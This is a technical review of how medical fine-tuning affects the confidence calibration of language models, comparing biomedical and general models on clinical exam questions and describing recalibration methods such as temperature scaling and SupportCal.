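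During training on known questions from OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, accuracy on the test set levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising. By the end, average confidence was above 85% for both right and wrong answers. Discrimination was also worse, with an AUROC of 0.77 at step 600, compared with 0.85 after training on unknown questions.

The pattern also appeared on MedMCQA, which the researchers changed so that the model had to write out the text of the correct option. It held for models from the Llama 2, Qwen and Mistral families, and for Llama 3 when they updated all its weights instead of using LoRA, a method that uses fewer computing resources by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged.

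The gradient helps explain the difference. On a known question, the correct option already has the highest probability, so training can only raise that probability and cannot improve accuracy. On an unknown question, training first has to raise the correct option above the model's current choice, and accuracy and confidence rise together.

The researchers' selection of questions may also contribute. In a set of only questions the model can answer, its first choice is nearly always right, so near-certainty is calibrated for that set, even if the model sees each question only once. The same near-certainty is overconfidence on an ordinary test, which includes questions the model can't answer. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of repetition.

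Leaving out known questions doesn't reliably improve calibration. When Wang and colleagues removed a quarter of them, calibration improved on one science test but worsened on OpenBookQA.

Their results for fine-tuning without such selection suggest how far confidence can rise. None of the tasks in the table is medical. The last column is accuracy plus ECE.

| Task | Training questions | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Highest possible mean confidence |
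|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small training set | 580 | 78.0 | 0.205 | 0.985 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 81.4 | 0.165 | 0.979 |
| Winogrande, medium training set | 2,258 | 84.5 | 0.148 | 0.993 |
| OpenBookQA | 4,452 | 84.8 | 0.112 | 0.960 |
| BoolQ | 8,427 | 90.1 | 0.095 | 0.996 |

If the model was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence equals that limit, and it was almost certain of every answer. The two Winogrande rows use test sets of the same size and differ mainly in the amount of training data. ECE fell by 5.7 points and accuracy rose by 6.5 points with nearly four times as many training questions. Under the same assumption, the extra data improved calibration only by making more answers right, and mean confidence rose slightly.

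In other experiments, supervised fine-tuning improved calibration substantially. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that it cut the average calibration error of Qwen3-4B from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised the AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. The higher AUROC shows that training also made the model's confidence better at separating correct answers from wrong ones, which lowering every confidence score by the same amount would not do.

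The supervised runs by Yaldiz and colleagues show that a small training set does not by itself harm calibration. But their models were already overconfident at the start, and keeping only the best version of each may have avoided the overconfidence that develops later in training. Calibration can worsen much more when a well-calibrated model is trained repeatedly on the same questions.

### Option letters, written answers and dialogues

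Training on option letters applies the whole loss to the token that states the choice. If a written answer has 40 tokens and only one determines the diagnosis, that token gets 1/40 of the weight in the average loss. The other 39 mostly train the model on how such answers are worded.

Length matters less when the written answer is short. In the rewritten MedMCQA questions, nearly every token helped to identify the option, and fine-tuning on questions the model already knew still harmed calibration.

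Training on dialogues also teaches the model to imitate how certain the doctor sounds. Suppose doctors answer one kind of complaint with a firm diagnosis 90% of the time and a hedged one 10% of the time. The loss is lowest when the model also writes a firm diagnosis 90% of the time, even if its own diagnoses are right only 60% of the time. The doctors may have had good reason to be firm, such as years of practice or knowledge of the patient, but the model learns their wording without that knowledge.

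This loss does not compare stated confidence with whether the diagnosis was correct. Training on dialogues such as ChatDoctor's 100,000 conversations could therefore make a model sound more certain without changing its option probabilities much, and an evaluator who measured only those probabilities would miss the change. Training on option letters includes no examples of stated confidence, so it could change the option probabilities without much change in how certain the model sounds. These are predictions from the training objective, and testing them would require measuring both kinds of confidence before and after each kind of training.

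Preference tuning on medical answers could add to the problem if clinicians tend to choose firmly worded answers. Leng and colleagues found a similar bias in general reward models.

### Accuracy gains from medical fine-tuning

In *Tug of Watts*, a paper for a November 2026 workshop, Sudhi, Billi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 13 models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma families on medical questions. Each model can be compared directly with its own starting point, which gives 13 matched pairs. They trained the models with LoRA for up to five passes on 10,178 questions from MedQA, 18,000 from MedMCQA and 450 from PubMedQA (each used twice).

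Average accuracy rose for all 13 models. The largest model, Qwen3-14B, went from 74.7% to 81.0%, but most of that gain came from one group of tests.

| Test | Before (%) | After (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 71.3 | 72.3 | +1.0 |
| MedMCQA | 66.3 | 68.0 | +1.7 |
| PubMedQA | 76.4 | 79.8 | +3.4 |
| Six MMLU medical subjects | 76.4 | 84.9 | +8.4 |
| Average of all nine | 74.7 | 81.0 | +6.3 |

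The average gives each of the nine tests equal weight, so the six MMLU subjects account for 5.6 of the 6.3 points. The researchers didn't train on any MMLU questions. They scored the other three tests by comparing the probabilities of the options, but on MMLU the model's response had to match the expected option exactly, so a correct answer in the wrong form received no credit.

Part of the MMLU gain may therefore come from learning the answer format. The starting scores of the smaller Qwen3 models fit this explanation. Before fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model beat the 4-billion-parameter one on MedQA and MedMCQA but scored 3.7 points lower on MMLU. After fine-tuning, it scored higher on all three.

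Results on MedQA itself varied. Gemma 3 4B gained 7.3 points, while Llama 3.2 3B lost 1.7. Qwen3-14B gained 1.0, less than the standard error of about 1.3 reported for each of its two scores. The smallest Qwen3 model also lost 10.8 points on PubMedQA, where BioMistral had a similar but larger drop.

Sudhi and colleagues measured accuracy and energy use but not confidence. Because Qwen3-14B's accuracy on MedQA rose only slightly, an increase of more than 1 point in its mean confidence there would have widened any overconfidence gap or reduced any underconfidence. The model could already answer about 71% of the MedQA test questions, so it probably knew many of the training questions too. Wang and colleagues saw the most overconfidence when models were trained on questions they already knew.

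However, the training procedure may have limited the damage, because the researchers stopped each run when the loss on held-out questions stopped improving, and that loss penalises confident errors. They had already computed option probabilities for three of the tests, so they could calculate ECE for all 13 pairs without retraining any models.

### A medical version of Llama 3.1

Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared the confidence of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with that of UltraMedical, a medical model they describe as a fine-tuned variant of it. They read confidence from the option letters. In one task, the models had to pick the correct definition of a medical term in a patient record from five options. In the other, they had to judge whether a word in a record was medical jargon that a layperson wouldn't understand.

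The general model was more accurate on both tasks, scoring 76.1% versus 74.1% on definitions and 58.8% versus 53.1% on jargon. UltraMedical was also more overconfident on both, with lower accuracy among its high-confidence answers. Keng and Sun show this with calibration curves but don't give ECE values.

Lower accuracy can't easily explain the result on definitions. The two models' accuracy intervals overlap, and the difference shrank to 0.3 points when the researchers removed the instruction to act as a clinical assistant. The medical model seems to have become more confident on this task without much change in accuracy.

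UltraMedical had a different fault on the jargon task, where it labelled ordinary words as jargon. Half of the words in the task were jargon, so guessing would score 50%. UltraMedical was wrong on 368 words that the general model got right, and 367 of these were ordinary words, such as "elevated", "vaccination" and "tablet", that it had labelled as jargon. The general model was wrong on 197 words that UltraMedical got right, and 196 of these were jargon terms that it had labelled as ordinary.

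UltraMedical also had higher confidence when it made these errors. Its two option scores differed by 3.04 on average, compared with 1.64 for the general model. Those differences correspond to confidences of about 0.95 and 0.84.

This looks like a bias towards answering "jargon". Dividing the scores by a temperature would lower UltraMedical's confidence that "tablet" is jargon without changing its answer. Subtracting a constant from the score for "jargon" could correct both the answer and the confidence. Keng and Sun did something similar by reweighting the parts of the network that contributed to the choice, which reduced the weights of two that favoured "jargon" to almost zero. Accuracy rose from 53.1% to 56.1%.

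The comparison keeps the architecture and size fixed, but it doesn't isolate one stage of training. Keng and Sun acknowledge that UltraMedical's data and training procedure could both have affected the result. They tried to train a controlled version, but the resulting models weren't reliable enough to use. The tasks also differ from ordinary medical exam questions, where a tendency to label too much text as jargon may do little harm.

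### Medical image questions

The clearest claim that medical fine-tuning harms calibration comes from a study of models that answer questions about images. In *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked four such models for an answer and a confidence score on 1,179 closed-ended questions from three medical datasets. The table shows the averages over the three datasets.

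| Model | Type | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | Medical | 0.443 | 0.495 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | General | 0.327 | 0.564 |
| Molmo-7B | General | 0.277 | 0.519 |
| MedVLM-R1 | Medical, reinforcement learning | 0.256 | 0.496 |

Du and colleagues compare LLaVA-Med's ECE of 44.3% with Molmo's 27.7% and suggest that supervised fine-tuning on medical data may impair calibration. But the two models were built on different base models, so the 16.6-point gap also reflects their other differences.

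LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral is a closer comparison, since its name indicates that it uses a Mistral language model, as LLaVA-Med does. The two models' ECEs differ by 11.6 points on average, with gaps of 21.8 points on one question set, 8.7 on another and 4.3 on the third. They still aren't a matched pair, because LLaVA-NeXT is an upgraded version of LLaVA with stronger visual reasoning.

Differences in accuracy could explain much of the gap, but the published tables don't include accuracy. Confidence can't exceed 1, so if LLaVA-Med was overconfident throughout, an ECE of 0.443 means it answered at most about 56% of the questions correctly. If all four models stated nearly the same high confidence, ranking them by ECE would amount to ranking them by error rate.

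The AUROC values show that stated confidence was nearly useless for finding errors in any of the four models. In a variant of the test that asked for several guesses with a probability for each, LLaVA-Med's AUROC was exactly 0.5 on all three question sets, as it would be if the model gave every answer the same confidence. Medical training alone doesn't explain the poor discrimination, because Molmo, a general-purpose model, scored only 0.519.

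MedVLM-R1 had the lowest ECE of the four, which contradicts any general rule that medical models are more overconfident. The narrower claim about supervised fine-tuning could still hold, because MedVLM-R1's developers used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each sampled answer against the others in its group. Li and colleagues also found medical models better calibrated than general ones, on true-or-false statements. Evidently, either kind of model can be better calibrated when the models compared are unrelated.

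MedVLM-R1's result also does not show that reinforcement learning protects calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* reports that both GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable on general tasks. To learn how GRPO affected MedVLM-R1's calibration, a researcher would need to test the model it started from on the same questions.

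## General and medical models compared on the same clinical questions

In most comparisons of general and medical models, researchers give a mixed group of models the same questions. The results can help a hospital choose a model, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of medical training, because the models usually also differ in version, size or instruction tuning.

### Whether medical training improves accuracy

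The main evidence that medical training often fails to improve accuracy is Jeong and Garg's comparison of seven medical models with the general models they were built from, in which the medical model did worse more often than better. Subramanian, Schlegel and colleagues (2024), in *M-QALM*, got results more favourable to medical training when they tested 15 open models of 3 to 13 billion parameters on 22 medical question sets. On the multiple-choice sets, where guessing would score 27.7%, the LLaMA 7B base model scored 31.9%. Two medical models of the same size derived from LLaMA, ChatDoctor and MedAlpaca, scored 42.8% and 48.8%. Among the 13B models, the medical model PMC-LLaMA scored 53.7% and the LLaMA base model 44.1%.

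Some of this gain probably comes from learning to answer exam questions at all, since the LLaMA 7B base model barely beat guessing. General instruction tuning can teach the same skill. Flan-T5, an 11-billion-parameter model tuned this way, scored 56.5%, more than any of the medical models. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the medical models seemed to have no more medical knowledge than the available general ones.

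The researchers still see promise in medical training. Fine-tuning models on their own collection of medical questions gave encouraging results, even in specialist fields the questions didn't cover. PMC-LLaMA also scored 54% on MedQA, compared with 43% for Llama 2.

Ray, Kashyap and colleagues (2026), in *Do Clinical Question Answering Systems Really Need Specialised Medical Fine Tuning?*, call the belief that medical models are inherently better a "specialisation fallacy". Instead of retraining a model, they add a fixed vector v to its internal state h as it answers:

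h′ = h + αv

The vector is the average difference between the model's internal states for correct and incorrect answers, and α sets its strength. This raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points in all nine models tested.

But their results don't show that medical training is unnecessary. Without the added vector, the three medical models scored 78% to 81% and the six general ones 73% to 79%. With the vector, the medical model PubMedBERT scored highest, at 85%, one point ahead of the general model Gemma 3 27B. The test had only 216 questions, so each score has a standard error of almost 3 points.

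The choice of models is a bigger problem. The medical models, BioBERT, PubMedBERT and BioGPT, date from 2020 to 2022. BioBERT and PubMedBERT are encoders, which need a trained classifier to answer true-or-false questions, while the general chat models answered from a prompt. Ray and colleagues didn't compare any medical model with its base model or measure calibration.

### Ten models in eleven specialties

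*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) compared the accuracy and calibration of ten open models on 1,810 four-option questions. Of these, 870 came from MedQA and MedMCQA and covered six common specialties, such as cardiology and paediatrics. The other 940 covered five less common fields, such as clinical laboratory science and occupational therapy. Six of the models were general, two were trained to reason step by step, and two were biomedical. All ten were instruction-tuned, so the study has no base models.

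Medical training seemed to help the smaller biomedical model more. Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B was 1 to 6 points more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B in cardiology, obstetrics and gynaecology, neurology, infectious diseases and paediatrics, but about a point less accurate across the five less common fields combined (67.7% against 68.8%, calculated from the published results).

The larger biomedical model, OpenBioLLM-70B, averaged 75.2% in the six common specialties, while Llama 3.1 70B averaged 79.2%. Both scored about 81% in the less common fields. OpenBioLLM-70B was more accurate on five of the six question types, including treatment and diagnostic tests, but trailed by 5 points on diagnosis.

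Testoni and Calixto measured confidence by sampling ten answers to each question, reshuffling the options every time, and computing semantic entropy from how often the model chose each option. Semantic entropy worked better overall than token probabilities or stated confidence. Neither the biomedical models nor the reasoning models had consistently better uncertainty estimates than the general ones.

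The main results appear mostly as plots. An appendix gives numbers for every model, but these come from a repeat of the test at a sampling temperature of 1.0, which makes answers more varied than the 0.6 used in the main test.

| Model | Type | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | General | 42.2 | 0.101 | 0.868 | 0.153 |
| Mistral 7B | General | 47.4 | 0.078 | 0.665 | 0.293 |
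| Llama 3.1 8B | General | 58.3 | 0.048 | 0.806 | 0.176 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | Biomedical | 66.6 | 0.030 | 0.781 | 0.169 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | General | 60.2 | 0.040 | 0.708 | 0.225 |
| s1.1-32B | Reasoning | 83.7 | 0.081 | 0.852 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | General | 78.4 | 0.040 | 0.873 | 0.104 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | General | 77.4 | 0.036 | 0.858 | 0.112 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Biomedical | 69.9 | 0.093 | 0.856 | 0.140 |
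| DeepSeek-R1-70B | Reasoning | 76.7 | 0.119 | 0.898 | 0.113 |

These figures probably cover only the six common specialties, because Mistral 7B's score of 47.4% is close to its 46.5% average for those specialties in the main test. Its average over all eleven specialties in that test was about 57%.

Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B has the lowest ECE of the ten models (0.030), and OpenBioLLM-70B has the third highest (0.093). With 870 questions in ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of about 0.03 by chance, so an ECE of 0.030 is hard to distinguish from one of 0.048. The difference between OpenBioLLM-70B and Llama 3.1 70B (0.040) is more convincing. Both biomedical models have a slightly lower AUROC than the Llama 3.1 model of the same size.

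The table can't show whether medical training caused these differences. Judging by their names, both biomedical models are based on Llama 3, while the closest general models are from Llama 3.1, so the differences could come from Meta's changes between releases. OpenBioLLM-70B's result also depends on the sampling temperature. The model's accuracy in the common specialties was about 5 points lower at temperature 1.0 than in the main test, while Llama 3.1 70B lost less than 1 point.

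Testoni and Calixto also tested three of the 70B models with conformal prediction, aiming for sets that contain the right option 90% of the time. The method works in three steps:

1. Draw 20 answers to each of a set of calibration questions, and give each question a score of 1 minus the share of answers that chose the correct option.
2. Take the 90th percentile of these scores as the threshold.
3. For a new question, draw 20 more answers and keep every option whose own score, 1 minus its share, is no higher than the threshold.

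The threshold for Llama 3.1 70B was 0.65, which kept an option only if the model selected it in at least 7 of the 20 answers. OpenBioLLM-70B's threshold was 0.80, which required only 4 of 20.

| Model | Right option in the set (%) | Options per set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.5 | 1.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 93.8 | 1.18 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 90.1 | 1.40 |

OpenBioLLM-70B reached the target and Llama 3.1 70B missed it, although Llama had the better ECE. OpenBioLLM-70B's larger sets make it less useful to a clinician who wants a single answer. Testoni and Calixto write that biomedical models often look overconfident, probably because of their medical tuning. This result doesn't fit that description well, since the general model's sets were the ones that were too narrow.

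### Medical models on true-or-false statements

Li and colleagues found the clearest advantage for medical models. Meditron-7B and Me-LLaMA-13B were better calibrated than the general open models on true-or-false statements.

Three quarters of the statements are false, so a model that always answered "false" would be 75% accurate. The table gives the results for true and false statements equal weight, which would reduce that model's score to 50%.

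| Model or family | Correct on true statements (%) | Correct on false statements (%) | Equal-weight average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Me-LLaMA-13B | 79 | 85 | 82 |
| Meditron-7B | 74 | 84 | 79 |
| GPT models | 69 | 88 | 79 |
| Claude 3 models | 78 | 77 | 78 |
| Phi-3 models | 63 | 73 | 68 |
| Ministral-8B | 48 | 79 | 64 |
| Llama 3 models | 39 | 77 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5 models | 46 | 63 | 55 |

On this average, the medical models still beat every general open model and match or beat the proprietary ones, so their advantage in accuracy seems real.

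The medical models' advantage in calibration is less certain, because a difference in instruction tuning may explain it. According to the appendix's list of model sources, all the general open models were "Instruct" versions, while Meditron-7B and Me-LLaMA-13B were the versions released after further pretraining, without chat tuning. Post-training raised ECE in every model that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, so the medical models may look better calibrated only because they had no post-training. Size may also matter, since Me-LLaMA has 13 billion parameters and none of the general open models has more than 8 billion.

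The curves also seem to plot the probability that a statement is true, rather than confidence in the chosen answer, because they extend well below 0.5. Judging by its accuracies, Me-LLaMA probably answered "true" to about 31% of the statements. If those are the statements it gave a probability above 0.5, where its curve was close to ideal, then it was well calibrated on less than a third of the test.

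### Questions that mention sexual orientation or religion

A model's confidence should stay the same when a question includes a detail that doesn't affect the answer. *Calibrated?* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) tested this on nine general and biomedical models by adding one sentence to each of 2,364 MedQA questions about adult patients. The added sentence, such as "The patient is Catholic," gave the patient's sexual orientation, religion or both.

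They again drew ten answers per question. This time they defined confidence as

c = 1 − H / log 4

where H is the entropy of the chosen options. This measure can be much lower than plain agreement. If the ten answers split 6, 2, 1 and 1 over the four options, agreement is 0.60 but c is only 0.21. An ECE calculated from c is therefore specific to this scale.

The table compares the two biomedical models with the general models of the same size. The first four rows are for the original questions, and the last three show how the results changed when the researchers added that the patient identifies as homosexual.

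| | Llama 3.1 8B | Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | Llama 3.1 70B | OpenBioLLM-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 57.6 | 64.2 | 84.3 | 77.4 |
| Mean confidence | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| ECE | 0.173 | 0.175 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| AUROC | 0.835 | 0.760 | 0.860 | 0.901 |
| Change in accuracy (points) | −2.6 | −2.4 | −2.9 | −7.2 |
| Change in ECE | +0.008 | +0.036 | +0.019 | +0.019 |
| Change in Brier score | +5% | +14% | +29% | +32% |

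Biomedical and general models of the same size have almost the same ECE on the original questions. Both 8B models have an ECE of about 0.17, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 in the earlier benchmark. The two tests used different questions, prompts and sampling temperatures, and together these differences affected ECE more than the choice of a medical or general model did.

The AUROC ranking also depends on how confidence is measured. With semantic entropy, OpenBioLLM-70B separates right answers from wrong ones better than Llama 3.1 70B. With the log-probability of the option letter, Llama 3.1 70B has the higher AUROC, at 0.870 compared with 0.826 for OpenBioLLM-70B.

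Formatting may account for some of the small biomedical model's lead in accuracy. For 99.2% of questions, the researchers' program could identify the chosen option in at least half of Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B's ten answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was only 91.0%. Unreadable answers apparently counted as wrong.

Adding the sentence about homosexuality lowered accuracy in all nine models, although two of the drops weren't statistically significant. OpenBioLLM-70B had the largest drop, at 7.2 points. An equivalent sentence about heterosexuality lowered its accuracy by only 2.7 points, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the larger drop. Mentioning homosexuality in the opening description of the patient, instead of in a separate sentence, reduced the drop to 3.5 points.

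In both size groups, the Brier score worsened more in the biomedical model than in the general one, by 0.030 against 0.010 at 8B and by 0.032 against 0.023 at 70B. This suggests that medical training doesn't make a model's confidence less sensitive to irrelevant details. Because the biomedical models weren't trained from these general models, this comparison doesn't show that medical training increases the sensitivity.

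Mean confidence usually fell along with accuracy, but not always by enough. GPT-4.1-mini lost 3.1 points of accuracy but only 0.1 points of confidence, so a rule that sends low-confidence answers to a clinician would miss most of its new errors. GPT-5.1, the most accurate model at 89.2%, still lost 1.4 points, and it lost 3.8 points in a version of the test without answer options. In one case from that version, it correctly attributed a patient's kidney failure to liver cirrhosis, then switched with high confidence to an HIV-related explanation that the case description didn't support.

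### Stated confidence in general models and one medical model

Recent general models achieve high accuracy on medical exams, and the confidence some of them report is fairly well calibrated. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, published in June 2026, covers six proprietary models, all released in 2025 or earlier. The researchers asked each model 2,000 MedMCQA questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. They then showed the model its answer and asked for a certainty score from 0 to 100. The table gives averages over the specialties, and the last column is accuracy plus ECE.

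| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Highest possible mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6 | 0.060 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 0.063 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6 | 0.091 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6 | 0.092 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4 | 0.094 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7 | 0.127 | 0.98 |

Gemini 2.5 was more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but worse calibrated, and the researchers describe it as overconfident. Average ECE across the six models ranged from 0.041 on questions about skin to 0.141 on social and preventive medicine. Each specialty had only 100 questions, so chance inflates all these values. The study included no medical models and didn't report AUROC, but it provides a baseline that a new medical model should have to beat on the same questions.

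Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, recommend domain-specific fine-tuning as one way to reduce overconfidence. They tested 12 older models on 1,965 questions, made up of 655 licensing exam questions from five specialties and two rewordings of each. The models divided 100% confidence among the four answer options. Less accurate models tended to be more confident (r = −0.40), and every model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. The largest gap between the two in the published tables is 5.9 points, for Llama-3-70B, although the abstract gives the largest as 5.4 points, for GPT-4o.

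Omar and colleagues' results include a comparison relevant to fine-tuning, although they didn't test it as a remedy. One of their 12 models was OpenBioLLM-70B, which they call Llama OpenBio. It appears to descend from Llama-3-70B, so the two models in this comparison are more closely related than the pairs in Testoni and Calixto's work.

| | Llama-3-70B | OpenBioLLM-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 63.4 | 59.2 |
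| Mean confidence (%) | 57.3 | 77.9 |
| Overconfidence gap (points) | −6.1 | +18.7 |
| Confidence when right (%) | 59.5 | 77.7 |
| Confidence when wrong (%) | 53.6 | 78.1 |

The general model is slightly underconfident, while the medical model is badly overconfident. The medical model's gap between confidence and accuracy is 24.8 points higher, with 20.6 of those points coming from higher confidence and 4.2 from lower accuracy. Llama-3-70B's confidence differs slightly between right and wrong answers, but the medical model's does not. If the medical model was derived from the general one, this is evidence that ordinary medical fine-tuning does not cure overconfidence, though fine-tuning that targets confidence directly could still work.

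OpenBioLLM-70B is more confident than a general model by some measures but less confident by others. On the MedQA questions without added patient details, its mean confidence was lower than Llama 3.1 70B's with semantic entropy (0.75 against 0.86) and with option letters (0.86 against 0.93). The general model in this comparison was from a later release, so the reversal could come from either the model or how the researchers measured confidence.

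### The comparisons side by side

Comparisons between the most closely related medical and general models deserve the most weight. Further pretraining on medical papers slightly lowered BioMistral's expected calibration error in most languages. OpenBioLLM-70B and UltraMedical, both fine-tuned for medicine, were more overconfident than the general models most closely related to them. This is consistent with further pretraining and fine-tuning affecting confidence differently, but three models are too few to establish it. In comparisons between less closely related models, the medical model was sometimes better calibrated and sometimes worse.

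| Medical model and comparison | Parents matched? | Reading | Result for the medical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 (Labrak and colleagues) | Yes | Option letter | Lower ECE in six of seven translated languages |
| UltraMedical and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (Keng and Sun) | Reported parent, but several training differences | Option letter | More overconfident |
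| OpenBioLLM-70B and Llama-3-70B (Omar and colleagues) | Probably, judging by the names | Stated confidence | Much more overconfident |
| OpenBioLLM-70B and Llama 3.1 70B (Testoni and Calixto, eleven specialties) | No | Semantic entropy | Higher ECE, slightly lower AUROC |
| OpenBioLLM-70B and Llama 3.1 70B (Testoni and Calixto, original MedQA questions) | No | Semantic entropy | Same ECE, higher AUROC |
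| OpenBioLLM-70B and Llama 3.1 70B (Testoni and Calixto, original MedQA questions) | No | Option letter | Lower AUROC |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B (Testoni and Calixto, eleven specialties) | No | Semantic entropy | Similar ECE, slightly lower AUROC |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B (Testoni and Calixto, original MedQA questions) | No | Semantic entropy | Same ECE, lower AUROC |
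| Meditron-7B and Me-LLaMA-13B and small general models (Li and colleagues) | No | Probability of "true" | Better calibration curves |
| LLaVA-Med and LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral (Du and colleagues) | No | Stated confidence | Higher ECE |

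## Recalibrating a finished model

A developer can correct a model's confidence without retraining the model. The standard methods fit a small function that converts the model's raw confidence into a corrected one.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. A developer fits and applies its one number, T, in four steps:

1. Set aside labelled questions that play no part in training or in the final test.
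2. Run the model on them and record its score for each option.
3. Find the T that minimises the log loss, −Σᵢ log softmax(zᵢ / T)[yᵢ], where zᵢ holds the option scores for question i and yᵢ is its correct option.
4. On every new question, divide the scores by that T before the softmax.

This loss is convex in 1/T, so a search can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one. Guo and colleagues report that about ten iterations are enough. An overconfident model gets a T above 1. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to its chosen answer on every two-option question and is right 80% of the time. The fitted T is then log(0.95/0.05) / log(0.80/0.20), or about 2.12, which lowers the model's confidence from 0.95 to 0.80.

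With four options, the probabilities might be 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. Setting T to 2 means taking the square root of each, which gives 0.949, 0.245, 0.173 and 0.100. Dividing these by their total, 1.467, gives new probabilities of about 0.65, 0.17, 0.12 and 0.07.

Dividing the logits by a positive T keeps the options in the same order, so the chosen answer and the accuracy stay the same. The order of confidences between questions can change a little when there are more than two options. Suppose one four-option question has a top probability of 0.60 with the rest split evenly, and another has probabilities of 0.58, 0.40, 0.01 and 0.01. At a T of 2, their confidences become 0.41 and 0.48, so the second question now ranks higher. Such swaps mostly involve questions whose confidences were already close, so AUROC barely changes.

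Temperature scaling can behave differently with free-text answers. When confidence is based on how often sampled answers agree in meaning, changing T affects which answers the model samples, and therefore its confidence. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that fitting a single temperature improved both discrimination and calibration in this setting.

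In many chat products and programming interfaces, users adjust the temperature by hand to make text more or less varied, whereas a calibration temperature is estimated from labelled data (*The Well-Tempered Classifier*, 2026).

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues applied temperature scaling to a chat model trained with human feedback. A single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed its calibration on several tasks. They warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort confidence in ways that no temperature could correct.

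### Temperatures for two Mistral models

Rasmussen and Qin fitted temperatures to BioMistral and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 on labelling sentences from medical abstracts. They used 200 sentences to fit each temperature and another 200 to test it, and they used summed scoring throughout. The table covers two prompts at three levels of numerical precision.

| | BioMistral | Mistral Instruct v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
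| Fitted temperature | 1.25 to 1.67 | 2.23 to 4.64 |
| ECE before scaling | 0.099 to 0.188 | 0.243 to 0.309 |
| ECE after scaling | 0.061 to 0.105 | 0.066 to 0.098 |
| Average ECE, before and after | 0.140, 0.082 | 0.280, 0.081 |

The Instruct model's average ECE was twice BioMistral's before scaling and almost identical to it afterwards. Most of the measured difference therefore seems to have been in sharpness, which scaling can correct with a single parameter.

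With only 200 test sentences, even a perfectly calibrated model with confidences spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 would have a measured ECE of about 0.08 by chance. After scaling, both models could therefore be close to perfectly calibrated, or their true calibration errors could still differ by a few points.

BioMistral's lower temperatures fit the idea that further pretraining on plain text undoes some of the sharpening from instruction tuning. But the two models were not trained from the same starting model, so comparing them can't test that idea properly.

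The best temperature also depends on the prompt. The Instruct model needed a T of 4.0 to 4.6 with one prompt and 2.2 to 2.6 with the other. For a given model and prompt, changing the precision moved the fitted value by at most one step on the search grid, or about 16%. A hospital that rewrites its prompt should fit the temperature again, even if the model hasn't changed.

### Fitting a temperature without labels

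Labelled clinical questions are expensive. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SupportCal*, avoid them by using the model's own base version as the reference. They choose the T that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's, by minimising

Σₙ wₙ · KL(p_base,ₙ ‖ softmax(zₙ / T))

where wₙ is the weight of question n. Base models are often well calibrated on multiple-choice exams, so matching them should also bring confidence closer to accuracy.

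The difficulty is that the two versions often give different answers. In the median pair that Luo and colleagues examined, their answers differed on 28.9% of MedMCQA questions. If the tuned model gives A nearly all the probability and the base model ranks B first, no temperature T can rank B above A in the tuned model. The closest it can get to the base model's probabilities is an almost even spread across the answers, so these questions push T too high. An earlier method, DACA, excludes all of them.

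SupportCal instead gives these questions a reduced weight. It divides the base model's probability for the tuned model's choice by the base model's probability for its own top choice. It then multiplies this ratio by the average of the same ratio in a few other base models. If the base model gives 0.3 to the tuned model's choice and 0.5 to its own, the ratio is 0.6. If the other base models' ratios average 0.5, the question's weight is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

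The researchers tested 12 general models on MedMCQA, pairing each with its own base version. The table gives ECE for four of them and the average for all 12.

| Model | Uncorrected | Stated confidence | DACA | SupportCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.504 | 0.536 | 0.092 | 0.029 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.231 | 0.285 | 0.030 | 0.028 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.271 | 0.334 | 0.063 | 0.046 |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 0.249 | 0.282 | 0.128 | 0.103 |
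| Average of 12 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.067 | 0.051 |

This is good evidence that a single temperature can remove most of the overconfidence that general post-training causes on medical exam questions. It also covers many more questions and models than the Mistral test. SupportCal's average advantage over DACA is small by comparison, at 1.6 points.

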